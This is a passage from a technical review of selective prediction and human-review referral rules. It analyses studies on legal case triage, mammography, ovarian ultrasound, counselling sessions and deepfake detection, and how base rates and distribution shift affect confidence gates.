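The simplest remedy is to choose the rule on one set of labelled cases and count its errors on another. The analyst can also use the same cases for both and apply a Bonferroni correction for the 20 pairs. If the rule makes no errors, this correction raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* develops a guarantee for pairs of thresholds that an analyst chooses after seeing the data.

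Recalibration also uses up labels, because the estimate of r(c, u) will look better than it is on the data used to fit it. An analyst who fits r, searches for a cut-off and then certifies the result needs three separate sets of labelled cases. Two are enough if the cut-off comes from the cost rule, since no search is needed. When errors are rare, the certification set may have to be the larger of the two.

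### Triage of human-rights cases

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested both the combination of uncertainty tools and a tuned abstention rule on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts of each case whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Saka, the only author, works for the company JudicialMind, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

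Each system first scores every paragraph of facts by how strongly it suggests a violation. Saka got these scores from two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and from a simple regression on word frequencies. Several tools then combine the scores. One updates the odds of a violation paragraph by paragraph with Bayes' rule, another works similarly but gives less weight to overlapping paragraphs, and a third uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which leaves part of the belief unassigned.

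Combining the tools did not improve discrimination between cases with and without a violation. On 200 cases, half with a violation, the AUROC fell from 0.851 for GPT-5.5's own probability to 0.783 after the combination. For Opus 4.8, it fell from 0.830 to 0.816. The word-frequency regression had an AUROC of 0.837 with a plain average of its scores and 0.831 with the combination. According to Saka, this is because the tools only rearrange the information already in the scores.

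The combination also made calibration much worse, raising Opus 4.8's expected calibration error from 0.158 to 0.457. The Bayesian formula counts any paragraph scored below the base rate of 0.898 as evidence against a violation. In the study's worked case, nine paragraphs with scores from 0.56 to 0.97 produced a violation probability of only 0.121, although the Court found a violation. This contradicts Saka's explanation that the formula worsened calibration by pulling probabilities towards the more common outcome, a violation.

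Saka still argues that the combination helps decide which cases to automate, because it caught 87% of Opus 4.8's errors, compared with 69% without it. But it did so by withholding more cases, clearing only 21.5% instead of 50.6%. The cases it cleared were also less reliable. Dividing the uncaught errors by the cases cleared gives an error rate of about 22% with the combination and 14% without it. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern, with error rates of 20% and 12%.

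The tuned version drops Dempster–Shafer theory, recalibrates the score and uses a separate confidence cut-off for each predicted outcome. It chooses the cut-offs that clear the most cases, using a binomial bound to keep the error rate under a limit. Saka tested it on the full 1,000 cases by repeatedly setting the cut-offs on one half and checking them on the other. The table gives the results for a target accuracy of 95%. Its last column shows the share of errors that would be caught by withholding the same number of cases at random.

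| System | Cases cleared | Accuracy on cleared cases | Errors caught | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.1% | 85.9% | 72.1% | 70.9% |
| Tuned | 14.0% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 86.0% |

The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right 89.8% of the time. The untuned system was less accurate than that on the cases it cleared, and it caught hardly more errors than random selection would. The tuned system was wrong on only 3.2% of the cases it cleared, compared with 10.2% for always answering "violation", but lawyers would still have to read 86% of the cases.

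Saka reports in the abstract that 0.5% of errors escaped review, but the study defines this figure as the share of all cases that the system both cleared and got wrong. Of the errors, 3.7% escaped. The result is also weak evidence about language models. Saka had their scores for only 200 cases, so the 1,000-case test seems to rely on the word-frequency regression.

The guarantee held only for violations, where the error rate exceeded its limit in 1.5% of the random splits, well within the intended 5%. For cases without a violation, it exceeded the limit in 46% of the splits. Saka attributes this to the small number of such cases. The shortage is worse than the study suggests, because the exact 95% upper bound for 25 cases without an error is 11%, not the reported 7%. Certifying an error rate below 5% takes at least 59 error-free cases without a violation.

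## Sending confident predictions to human reviewers

Reviewers miss some of a model's errors and change some of its correct answers, but the abstention rules above assume that they always find the right answer. Whether a confident prediction is worth reviewing therefore depends on the chance that a reviewer will correct it, which can differ greatly between predictions that are equally likely to be wrong.

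### Two photographs at 90% confidence

Suppose a detector labels two photographs genuine with 90% confidence, and each label does have a 10% chance of being wrong. The first photograph is a small copy, so heavily compressed that no detail remains to show whether it is synthetic, and a reviewer can do no better than keep the detector's answer. The second is sharp, so a reviewer who enlarges it can tell from the lettering on the shop signs whether it is synthetic, and will correct the label if it is wrong.

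The expected benefit of a review is

benefit = E · P(error corrected) − E′ · P(correct answer overturned) − R

where E is the cost of an error that the reviewer could have corrected, E′ the cost of an error that the reviewer introduces, and R the cost of the review. If r is the risk that the prediction is wrong, a the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and b the share of correct answers that the reviewer overturns, then

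benefit = r·a·E − (1 − r)·b·E′ − R

Chow's cost rule is the special case in which a is 1 and b is 0. If either kind of error costs €100 and a review costs €5, reviewing the second photograph gains €10 − €5 = €5 on average, while reviewing the first loses €5. A reviewer who guesses by changing one answer in ten at random corrects 1% of such labels and makes 9% wrong, so each review loses €13 on average.

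The result also depends on what information the reviewer has. A reviewer who can trace the first photograph back to the camera file may be able to settle the case after all.

### Why overturned answers matter more at high confidence

The more confident an accurate model is, the more correct answers a reviewer can wrongly change. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence are wrong. The reviewer here corrects 80% of errors and overturns 5% of correct answers. The flag marks 200 predictions with a 21% risk of error and leaves 800 with a 1% risk.

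| Predictions reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40.0 | 47.5 | −7.5 |
| The 200 flagged | 33.6 | 7.9 | +25.7 |
| The other 800 | 6.4 | 39.6 | −33.2 |

Having this reviewer check every prediction makes the results worse, even if the reviewer's time is free. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, review improves accuracy only when b is below a·r/(1 − r), which is 4.2% at 95% confidence and 0.8% at 99% for this reviewer. A second estimate is therefore more useful with fallible reviewers than with perfect ones, because it also shows which predictions not to review.

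### What variance could show about the value of review

For an ideal forecaster, variance says nothing about the risk of error at a given confidence. It can still say something about whether a review would help. Suppose the candidate functions of such a forecaster give the following probabilities for three images, each with a mean of 0.90:

| Image | Probabilities under the candidate functions | Variance | Risk of error now | Risk if one knew the right function |
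|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All give 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 90% of the weight on 1.00, 10% on 0 | 0.09 | 10% | 0% |
| C | Half the weight on 0.80, half on 1.00 | 0.01 | 10% | 10% |

If p is the probability under one candidate and μ the mean, the most that a reviewer could gain by learning which candidate is right is

E[max(p, 1 − p)] − max(μ, 1 − μ)

That is 0.10 for image B and zero for the other two. A review can correct a label only if the candidates' probabilities fall on both sides of 0.5. For image C, they vary somewhat but all fall on the same side, so learning more would change the confidence but not the label.

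Using variance to choose which confident predictions people review gives Keynes's weight of evidence some practical use. This also requires that the reviewer has relevant information the model lacks, and that the variance reflects gaps in what the model has learned. Djupskås and colleagues found that dropout variance did not rise where training data were missing, so Monte Carlo dropout may not meet the second condition. Testing the idea would require the true labels and records of which errors reviewers corrected.

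### Assuming reviewers who are right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time

*Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* (Moon, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how reviewers' accuracy changes the results of referral. The system interviews a child and then judges whether the conversation shows neglect, emotional abuse, physical abuse or sexual abuse. Its result for a session counts as right only if all four judgements are right. The system sends the sessions it is least confident about to a counsellor.

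No counsellors took part in this test. Moon and colleagues assumed that counsellors would be right on a fixed share of the sessions referred to them. The table shows the share of 321 test sessions that got the right final answer when the system used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and referred sessions based on its confidence.

| Sessions reviewed | Reviewer always right | Reviewer right 90% of the time | Reviewer right 80% of the time |
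|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 6.2% | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| 12.5% | 0.935 | 0.922 | 0.910 |
| 25.2% | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.928 |
| 56.4% | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.887 |
| All | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

Reviewing more predictions never makes the results worse if the reviewer is perfect, but if the reviewer is right 80% of the time, reviewing every prediction is much worse than reviewing none.

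In the first rows, 8 of the model's roughly 30 errors were among the 20 least confident sessions. The model was right on 12 of those 20, while a reviewer with 80% accuracy would be right on 16. The next 20 sessions contained only one error, so the model was right on 19, compared with 16 for the reviewer. Referral should stop once the model's accuracy in the next batch exceeds the reviewer's.

The row for 25.2% doesn't fit this arithmetic. If perfect review of 81 sessions gives an accuracy of 0.963, the model must be right on 228 of the other 240. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would then bring overall accuracy to 0.912, not the 0.928 in the table. Nearby rows have the same problem. If the perfect-reviewer column is correct, a reviewer with 80% accuracy should read about 6% of the sessions, not 25%.

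Moon and colleagues tested confidence and entropy, but no second estimate. The results for their other model, Polyglot-Ko-5.8B, show why one might be needed. The model gave a confidence of 1.0000, to four decimal places, on 279 sessions, and the published figures imply that about 17 of those predictions were wrong. Entropy is sensitive to smaller departures from certainty, and referring every session with an entropy above zero caught about 8 of the 17 errors. The other 9 were among 255 sessions with an entropy of zero, which neither score can rank.

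### Ranking by machine error minus human error

A fixed reviewer accuracy is a convenient assumption, but people also find some cases harder than others. The formula for the value of review has a simple form that allows for this. Let g be the chance that the model is wrong on a case and f the chance that the reviewer is. The cases that both get wrong cancel out, so

P(error corrected) − P(correct answer overturned) = g − f

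and, with equal costs, the benefit of a review is E(g − f) − R. Suppose the model has a 20% risk of error on one scan and a 5% risk on another, and doctors have risks of 25% and 1%. Model uncertainty puts the first scan at the head of the queue, although a doctor would on average make the answer worse. The second scan is the one to send.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, built an early system on this principle. The task was to decide from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient with diabetes needed to see a specialist about damage to the retina. They proceeded as follows:

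1. Train a network to grade the photographs, and turn its output into a yes-or-no decision.
2. Train one small network to predict from the main network's internal features whether the main network will be wrong, and another to predict whether doctors will disagree with one another.
3. Rank the images by predicted human error minus predicted machine error, and let the algorithm decide a share α of them, starting from the top.
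4. Divide the doctors' time among the remaining images. If there is time for one reading per image overall and the algorithm decides half the images, each of the others gets two readings.

Raghu and colleagues judged the results against grades that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best division of images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, although doctors were more accurate than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. Some of the gain came from giving those images more readings. The 3.5% is the best result from many tested values of α, so a share fixed in advance might do slightly worse.

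The same experiment included a ranking by the algorithm's own uncertainty, m(1 − m), where m is its probability that the patient needs a specialist. That ranking also beat both doctors and algorithm alone, but by less than the ranking by predicted errors. It picked out 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors, compared with 44% for the ranking by predicted errors. The learned predictors used internal features as well as the final probability, so the difference is evidence that information beyond confidence can help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better predictions of the algorithm's errors rather than the doctors'.

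Later systems directly learn when to hand a case to a person, an approach known as learning to defer. The model trains on cases that have both a true label and a human answer, and defers when the person seems more likely than the model to be right. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) objects that most such work assumes people make the same decisions when working with an AI system as they do alone.

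### When more referral makes a joint system worse

The balance between model and reviewer also matters when researchers compare uncertainty scores. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, measured the errors of the whole system:

joint error = model errors on the cases it answers + doctors' errors on the cases it refers

with both terms as shares of all cases. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the examinations, about 14 for each, so the researchers could use actual human answers instead of an assumed accuracy. Doctors also made more errors on the cases about which the model was less certain, but there they were still more accurate than the model.

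The joint system did better than either the doctors or the model alone, but beyond a certain point, referring more cases made it worse. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, its F1 score, which combines the share of tumours found with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 4% higher than either's, and it used 75% less of the doctors' time.

Konuk and colleagues compared seven kinds of model, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and found that none was clearly best. On familiar data, an ordinary network did about as well as the others. A jointly trained ensemble was best at detecting its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.727 for the ordinary network. But it also had the lowest joint F1 score, averaging about 0.78 when the model answered between half and all of the cases, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary network. Its predictions were less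 accurate, so it had more errors to find. On images from unfamiliar hospitals, deep ensembles had a slight advantage.

These differences are small for a familiar test set of 278 patients. The comparison also tested each uncertainty score separately, so it doesn't show how much variance would help a hospital that already refers cases by confidence.

### Breast screening with two cut-offs on one score

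Breast screening is the best-studied use of these ideas because its programmes hold large archives of images with known outcomes. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and most of the images show no cancer. A reader's performance is summarised by sensitivity (the share of cancers the reader marks as suspicious) and specificity (the share of normal examinations the reader clears).

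Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, studied nearly 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites. Their network gives each examination a malignancy score from 0 to 1. The procedure, which they call decision referral, works like this:

1. If the score is below a lower cut-off, the system classes the examination as normal.
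2. If the score is above an upper cut-off, the system classes it as suspicious. This is the safety net.
3. If the score lies between the two, a radiologist decides without seeing the system's classification.

They chose the cut-offs on one set of women and tested them on others. The most demanding test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites whose data had not been used in training. The last column gives the share of examinations that the system correctly classed as normal.

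| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, clearing more and warning less | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, clearing less and warning more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but more accurate on the examinations it was confident about. In the main setting, automating those examinations improved both rates. The average radiologist reviewing them would have overturned more correct answers than errors.

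However, this was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every confident classification, right or wrong, and would read the remaining cases exactly as they had originally. Every cancer had been found by at least one of two readers, so the results don't cover cancers that both missed. Vara, the company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports a similar simulation on 122,969 examinations in Norway. A system scored each examination from 1 to 10. If it had cleared those scored 1 to 5 and two radiologists had read the rest, the radiologists' reading would have halved. The share of women with a detected cancer would have fallen from 0.61% to 0.60%, and the share recalled for further tests from 3.2% to 2.6%.

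Both studies used one score. They show that confidence can divide the work well, but they don't test a second estimate.

### Breast screening with a separate uncertainty measure

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues appear to have tested a system for reading mammograms in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Radiology, August 2025). The system produces a probability of malignancy and a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the examination. Otherwise, the system alone decides whether to recall the woman.

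RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, reports that the study used 41,469 Dutch examinations, with 332 cancers found by screening and 34 that appeared between screening rounds. The researchers chose both cut-offs on half the women and tested them on the other half. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations. The system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and the recall rates were also nearly equal. The system's AUC for telling cancers from normal examinations was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

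*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a trade summary of the study, adds that the researchers compared eight uncertainty measures. Some were based on the spread of Monte Carlo dropout runs and others on the probability itself. Three allowed the system to take over some examinations without a loss of performance. The best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region of the image.

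With two possible outcomes, this measure is close to confidence on another scale, and three examples in RSNA's release support this. They have malignancy scores of 30, 40 and 44 out of 100, and uncertainties of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98. If those uncertainties are entropies in bits, they correspond to probabilities of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, which rise in the same order as the scores. The two measures may not match exactly for every examination, because the malignancy score combines all the suspicious regions and the uncertainty uses only one. But the rule probably works much like Leibig and colleagues' two cut-offs, with the system clearing low scores, recalling high ones and referring those in between.

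The trade summary also compares the rule with a simpler one that clears examinations with a low malignancy score and sends all the others to radiologists. Radiologists had to read 91.1% of examinations under the simpler rule, instead of 61.9%. This difference may come largely from automatic recalls, which the simpler rule doesn't allow, rather than from the separate uncertainty estimate. Automatic recalls can find cancers that radiologists missed, which can make up for cancers the system clears by mistake. Under the simpler rule, any cancer cleared by mistake is a net loss. A fair test of the uncertainty estimate would compare the rule with one that uses two cut-offs on the malignancy score, one for clearing examinations and one for automatic recalls.

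In an earlier experiment, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) compared variance with entropy more directly. A network classified 6,477 suspicious regions repeatedly with random layers skipped, and either the variance of its outputs or the entropy of their average was used to find the half it was most certain about. At the same specificity as two radiologists, its sensitivity was 92.1% over all regions. In the most certain half, it was 96.9% with variance and 97.1% with entropy. Variance was a good measure of certainty, but no better than entropy. The experiment didn't combine the two measures, so variance might still have added something to entropy.

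| Study | Signal that decided which cases went to people | Tested a second estimate in addition to confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, mammograms | Two cut-offs on one malignancy score | No |
| Norwegian simulation, mammograms | One cut-off on one score | No |
| Verboom and colleagues (2025), mammograms | Entropy of a mean probability, with a malignancy score | Probably not in effect |
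| Verboom and colleagues (2024), breast lesions | Variance or entropy | No, each on its own |
| Konuk and colleagues, ovarian tumours | Confidence or one of several uncertainty scores | No, each on its own |
| Moon and colleagues, counselling sessions | Confidence or entropy | No |
| Raghu and colleagues, eye photographs | Predicted machine and human error | Yes, but with human error included |

The 2025 study also shows that a programme can have radiologists review some confident predictions with little extra work. The system would have made 19% of the recalls by itself, or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations. Verboom suggested in the release that people may find the system more acceptable if radiologists check those recalls too. This would raise the share of examinations that radiologists read only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. But the checks could remove some of the benefit, because a radiologist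 might dismiss a cancer the system had correctly found.

Checking the examinations that the system confidently clears takes far more work. In Leibig and colleagues' main setting, about 3% of cancers in the data used to set the cut-offs scored below the lower cut-off. If six women in 1,000 have a cancer and the same share of cancers scores below the cut-off elsewhere, there would be roughly one cancer in every 3,500 examinations the system clears. A radiologist would have to read all 3,500 to have a good chance of finding it.

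### Vigilance when errors are rare

A reader who sees one cancer in 3,500 images may also be less likely to recognise it. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something. They usually raise fewer false alarms too, so both a and b in the formula can fall.

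Neither change necessarily makes it worthwhile to review a group of predictions with few errors. In the earlier example, only 8 of the 800 unflagged predictions are wrong. Suppose the reviewer becomes so used to correct answers that they fix half of the errors instead of 80%, and overturn 1% of correct answers instead of 5%. They then fix 4 errors and introduce about 8. About one in five of the 200 flagged predictions is wrong, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. A second estimate that concentrates errors in this way may improve the reviewer's performance as well as the choice of cases.

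Referral rules differ in how they change the mix of cases radiologists see. In the Norwegian simulation, clearing the examinations with the lower half of scores would roughly double the share of cancers among those left for radiologists, from about 0.6% to 1.2%. In the Dutch study, the system decided the examinations it confidently classified as cancer as well as those it confidently classified as normal. The cancer rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among the examinations it referred and 9.8 per 1,000 among those it decided, so radiologists would have seen cancers about as often as before, but less obvious ones. Neither simulation could measure how radiologists would respond to the new mix, because both used readings made under the old one.

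An organisation can measure reviewers' vigilance by adding cases with known errors to the review pile. If a reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimated share of errors corrected is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%. Adding 40 planted errors to 800 predictions raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 6%, so the reviewer may do better in the test than in ordinary work. Spreading the planted cases over a longer period reduces this problem.

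### Automation bias and whether to show the model's answer

Reviewers who can see a model's answer may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Hiding the answer avoids this, but reviewers then decide from scratch and will sometimes reject a correct answer they would otherwise have accepted.

The better choice can depend on which predictions go to review. Suppose a reviewer who sees the model's answer corrects 50% of errors and overturns 1% of correct answers, while one who works without it corrects 90% and overturns 10%. For the same 1,000 predictions, the changes in the number of correct answers are:

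| Predictions reviewed | Reviewer sees the answer | Reviewer works without it |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 flagged | +19.4 | +22.0 |
| All 1,000 | +15.5 | −50.0 |

A reviewer's independent judgement is more useful when the model has a substantial chance of being wrong. When 95% of the predictions are correct, the reviewer's own mistakes outweigh the benefit of review.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* showed that what reviewers were told significantly changed their accuracy. The experiments used images from conservation work and varied whether the message to the reviewer gave the AI's prediction and whether it said that the system had deferred the case. A simulation that reuses decisions people made alone would miss this effect, and Leibig and colleagues' results depend on such decisions.

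Withholding a prediction can also cause errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI system that hid the predictions most likely to mislead them. This partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to their treatment decisions. But when the clinicians learned that the system had abstained, they made significantly more false negative errors, missing conditions that were present. Perhaps some took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. A hospital that refers uncertain scans could therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the more dangerous kind, and overall accuracy might not show the change.

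Another option is to show the model's answer only after the reviewer has made a judgement. Leibig and colleagues propose a safety net in which the radiologist reads the mammogram first and sees a warning only if they judged it unsuspicious but the system classified it as suspicious with high confidence. The first reading stays independent, and the radiologist is interrupted only when the two readings differ. The radiologist can still dismiss a correct warning or accept a false one.

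A third person can settle such disagreements. Konuk and colleagues tested an arrangement in which the model and a less experienced doctor assess each patient separately, and an expert decides if they disagree or the model abstains. Performance then varied less with the kind of model and the number of cases it answered. This takes more of the doctors' time than letting the model answer first, and it can't catch an error that the model and the first doctor both make. The Dutch system would have confidently cleared only one cancer found at screening, and that was close to being such an error. The first of the two original radiologists had also judged the mammogram normal, but the second had marked it as suspicious.

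## Operating conditions under which a rule holds

The same rule for sending confident, high-variance predictions to reviewers can pass one test and fail another. An organisation therefore needs to know the operating conditions of a test to judge whether the published result applies to its own work. At least eight conditions matter for a rule that uses both confidence and a second estimate. The entries below are for an imaginary newsroom that checks photographs.

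| Condition | Example entry | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Press photographs of politicians, lightly compressed | Other images may be wrong more often at the same confidence |
| Base rate | 1% of incoming images are synthetic | The same score can stand for a very different risk |
| Model version | Network weights of 3 March, 20% dropout | Scores and variances move to a new scale |
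| Number of runs | 20 | Fewer runs give a noisier variance |
| Band and cut-offs | Review if confidence is 0.85 to 0.95 and variance exceeds 0.004 | The rule selects different images |
| Error costs | €20 for a false alarm, €100 for a missed deepfake | The acceptable risk changes |
| Review capacity | 200 images a day, and the rest wait | Flagged images may go out unread |
| Date of validation | Images from January to March 2026 | New image generators appear |

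Image compression alone can change the population. When Gardoș saved the test images at a JPEG quality of 10 instead of 95, ResNet-18's accuracy with 20 dropout runs fell from 94.8% to 89.7%. EfficientNet-B4's fell only from 98.2% to 97.5%, so the effect also depends on the model.

The number of runs matters because a variance estimated from only a few runs is uncertain. Suppose the probabilities from different runs follow a normal distribution, and an image's true variance is twice the cut-off. With 20 runs, the measured variance falls below the cut-off and the rule misses the image about 5% of the time, compared with about 36% with 5 runs. A newsroom that uses fewer runs to save computing time therefore changes the rule, even if it keeps the cut-off of 0.004.

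The cut-off also has to be a fixed number, because a median split works on a test set but cannot be applied to a single new photograph. The number suits only the model and dropout rate for which the newsroom chose it.

A good rule can fail when reviewers don't have time to read every prediction it flags. In the earlier example, a flag marked 200 of 1,000 predictions, with a 21% risk of error, and left 800 with a 1% risk. If reviewers have time for only 120 of the 200 and the system releases the other 80 unread, those 80 contain about 17 errors. The error rate among unread predictions then rises from 1% to 2.8%.

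The costs behind a rule can change suddenly. With the costs used earlier, a "synthetic" label needed review if its risk of error was above 10%. If a false alarm during an election campaign costs €200 instead of €20, that limit drops to 1%, and most of the labels that passed before now need review.

### A base rate of 1% instead of 50%

Gardoș's images were half synthetic and half genuine. In most newsrooms, synthetic images are probably much rarer, and this changes what a score means.

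Suppose a detector is calibrated on a set with equal numbers of synthetic and genuine images, and it gives an image a 0.95 probability of being synthetic. The odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1. Because the set is balanced, this score must be 19 times as frequent among synthetic images as among genuine ones, so its likelihood ratio is 19.

Now suppose only 1% of incoming images are synthetic, while the images of each kind look the same as before. The likelihood ratio is still 19, but the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

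new odds = 19 × 1/99 = 0.192

new probability = 0.192/1.192 = 0.16

Counting images gives the same answer. Suppose 3.8% of synthetic images and 0.2% of genuine ones score 0.95. Among 10,000 images, half of them synthetic, 190 synthetic and 10 genuine images get that score. If only 100 of the 10,000 are synthetic, about 4 synthetic and 20 genuine images get it. The detector's score is still 0.95, but about five out of six images with that score are genuine.

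For "synthetic" labels, the old confidence band from 0.85 to 0.95 now corresponds to true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.16, so it no longer selects confident cases. To be 95% sure that an image is synthetic, the newsroom would need an original score of about 0.9995. By contrast, a "genuine" label with 0.95 confidence is now wrong only about once in 2,000 cases. Any rule that uses the same confidence cut-off for both labels will therefore waste time checking "genuine" labels and let through errors among the "synthetic" ones.

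A change in the base rate can reverse the variance signal, so that high variance marks the safer predictions. Suppose that, in a band of predictions on balanced data, 8.5% of the low-variance "synthetic" labels and 11.5% of the high-variance ones are wrong. If only 1% of images are synthetic, those error rates rise to 90.2% and 92.8%. An engineer who corrects the probabilities for this base rate will relabel all these images as genuine. The new labels are wrong for 9.8% of the low-variance images and 7.2% of the high-variance ones.

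The correction is easy, but it needs the new base rate. If 3% of the images are synthetic, a score of 0.95 means a probability of 0.37, more than twice what it would be at 1%. The correction also assumes that the images within each class haven't changed, and new image generators break that assumption.

### Unseen image generators

Gardoș tested this on images from whole families of generators held out of training. The table compares the results with those on the ordinary test set. All results use 20 dropout runs.

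| Network and images | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, familiar generators | 96.5% | 0.999 | 0.072 |
| EfficientNet-B4, unseen generators | 89.5% | 0.948 | 0.062 |
| ResNet-18, familiar generators | 92.7% | 0.994 | 0.139 |
| ResNet-18, unseen generators | 85.5% | 0.915 | 0.082 |

EfficientNet-B4's error rate tripled and ResNet-18's doubled. Calibration error rose with dropout off but fell for both networks with 20 dropout runs, so Gardoș's statement that it rose holds only with dropout off. The networks were probably underconfident on familiar images, so the drop in accuracy brought it closer to their confidence. An organisation that monitored only the expected calibration error (ECE) would have seen an improvement while the detector was getting worse.

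Gardoș did not repeat the confidence-band analysis on these images, so the claimed error gap of 0.03 to 0.04 is untested under shift. There may also have been too few images for that analysis. All ten published accuracies on unseen generators are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a set of only 200 images. With a set that size, EfficientNet-B4 would have made 21 errors across the four bands.

Repeating the same analysis would also miss any new generator's images that the detector calls genuine, because the bands exclude them.

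### Other second estimates under shift

A variance or entropy cut-off keeps working on unfamiliar data only if the estimate rises when errors become more common. Whether it does seems to depend on the network. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares object detectors on ordinary photographs and on other renditions such as tattoos. On tattoos, Faster R-CNN's standard detection score fell by about 76%, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx's score fell by 69%, but its entropy hardly changed. An entropy cut-off that detected the decline in the first detector could miss it in the second.

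Ranking can also deteriorate. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that noise, blur and lower resolution cut the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0.764 to 0.186, while the uncertainty score's AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.765 to 0.655. A worthless score has an AUROC of 0.5, so the score's margin above chance fell by 42%, from 0.265 to 0.155. The paper gives the drops as 75% for overlap and 14% for AUROC, but the 14% is measured from 0. Mild noise and blur lowered the AUROC just as much, to 0.648.

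*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measures how far a classifier's accuracy at each level of coverage falls below what a perfect ranking of its predictions would give. The shortfall grew as distribution shift became more severe, both in simulations and on cancer images from a different hospital system.

The largest of these tests, reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), uses satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image networks and added artificial cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the images at five levels of severity. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to about zero as the corruption got worse.

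Part of that decline follows arithmetically from low accuracy. Accuracy averaged 15% under the heaviest cloud, and at that level even a perfect score that withheld only errors would raise it by less than two percentage points. Lehmann and colleagues also report a measure that subtracts the best achievable risk-coverage curve, which shows the same decline with less distortion. This excess area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle grade of cloud.

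The usual remedies did little. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean images, but the ECE of the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial data was still 0.40 under the middle grade of cloud. Ensembles helped somewhat at that grade but worsened one network's calibration at the highest. These ensembles were weaker than the ones described earlier because their members shared all their features and differed only in the final classifier. A Gaussian-process classifier, which is designed to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

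Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the network's internal features instead of its confidence, for instance by measuring the distance to the nearest training images. On ordinary photographs, proximity did predict errors among predictions of equal confidence, which supports this idea. In their own results, however, the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images were the more overconfident group, and their features also changed less when the images were corrupted. A distance computed from features that barely change may miss corruption such as cloud. The link between stable features and overconfidence isn't strict, since one of the networks whose features changed least was also the least overconfident of all.

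The method in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs the input from two different depths of the network and treats the difference between the reconstructions as uncertainty. The paper reports more accurate uncertainty estimates on several shifted datasets. A reviewer who already has confidence scores would still need to check whether the method distinguishes correct from incorrect predictions of equal confidence before relying on it.

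### Two conditions for a confidence gate

An organisation can test some of this before it deploys a rule. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies systems that act on a prediction when its confidence c is at least t and otherwise fall back on a safe default, such as a list of popular films. Raising t should make the remaining predictions more accurate. Doku gives two conditions:

- Rank alignment (C1): if one prediction has higher confidence than another, its expected accuracy is at least as high.
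- No inversion zones (C2): for any two levels a < b, predictions with confidence between a and b are on average no more accurate than those with confidence of b or more.

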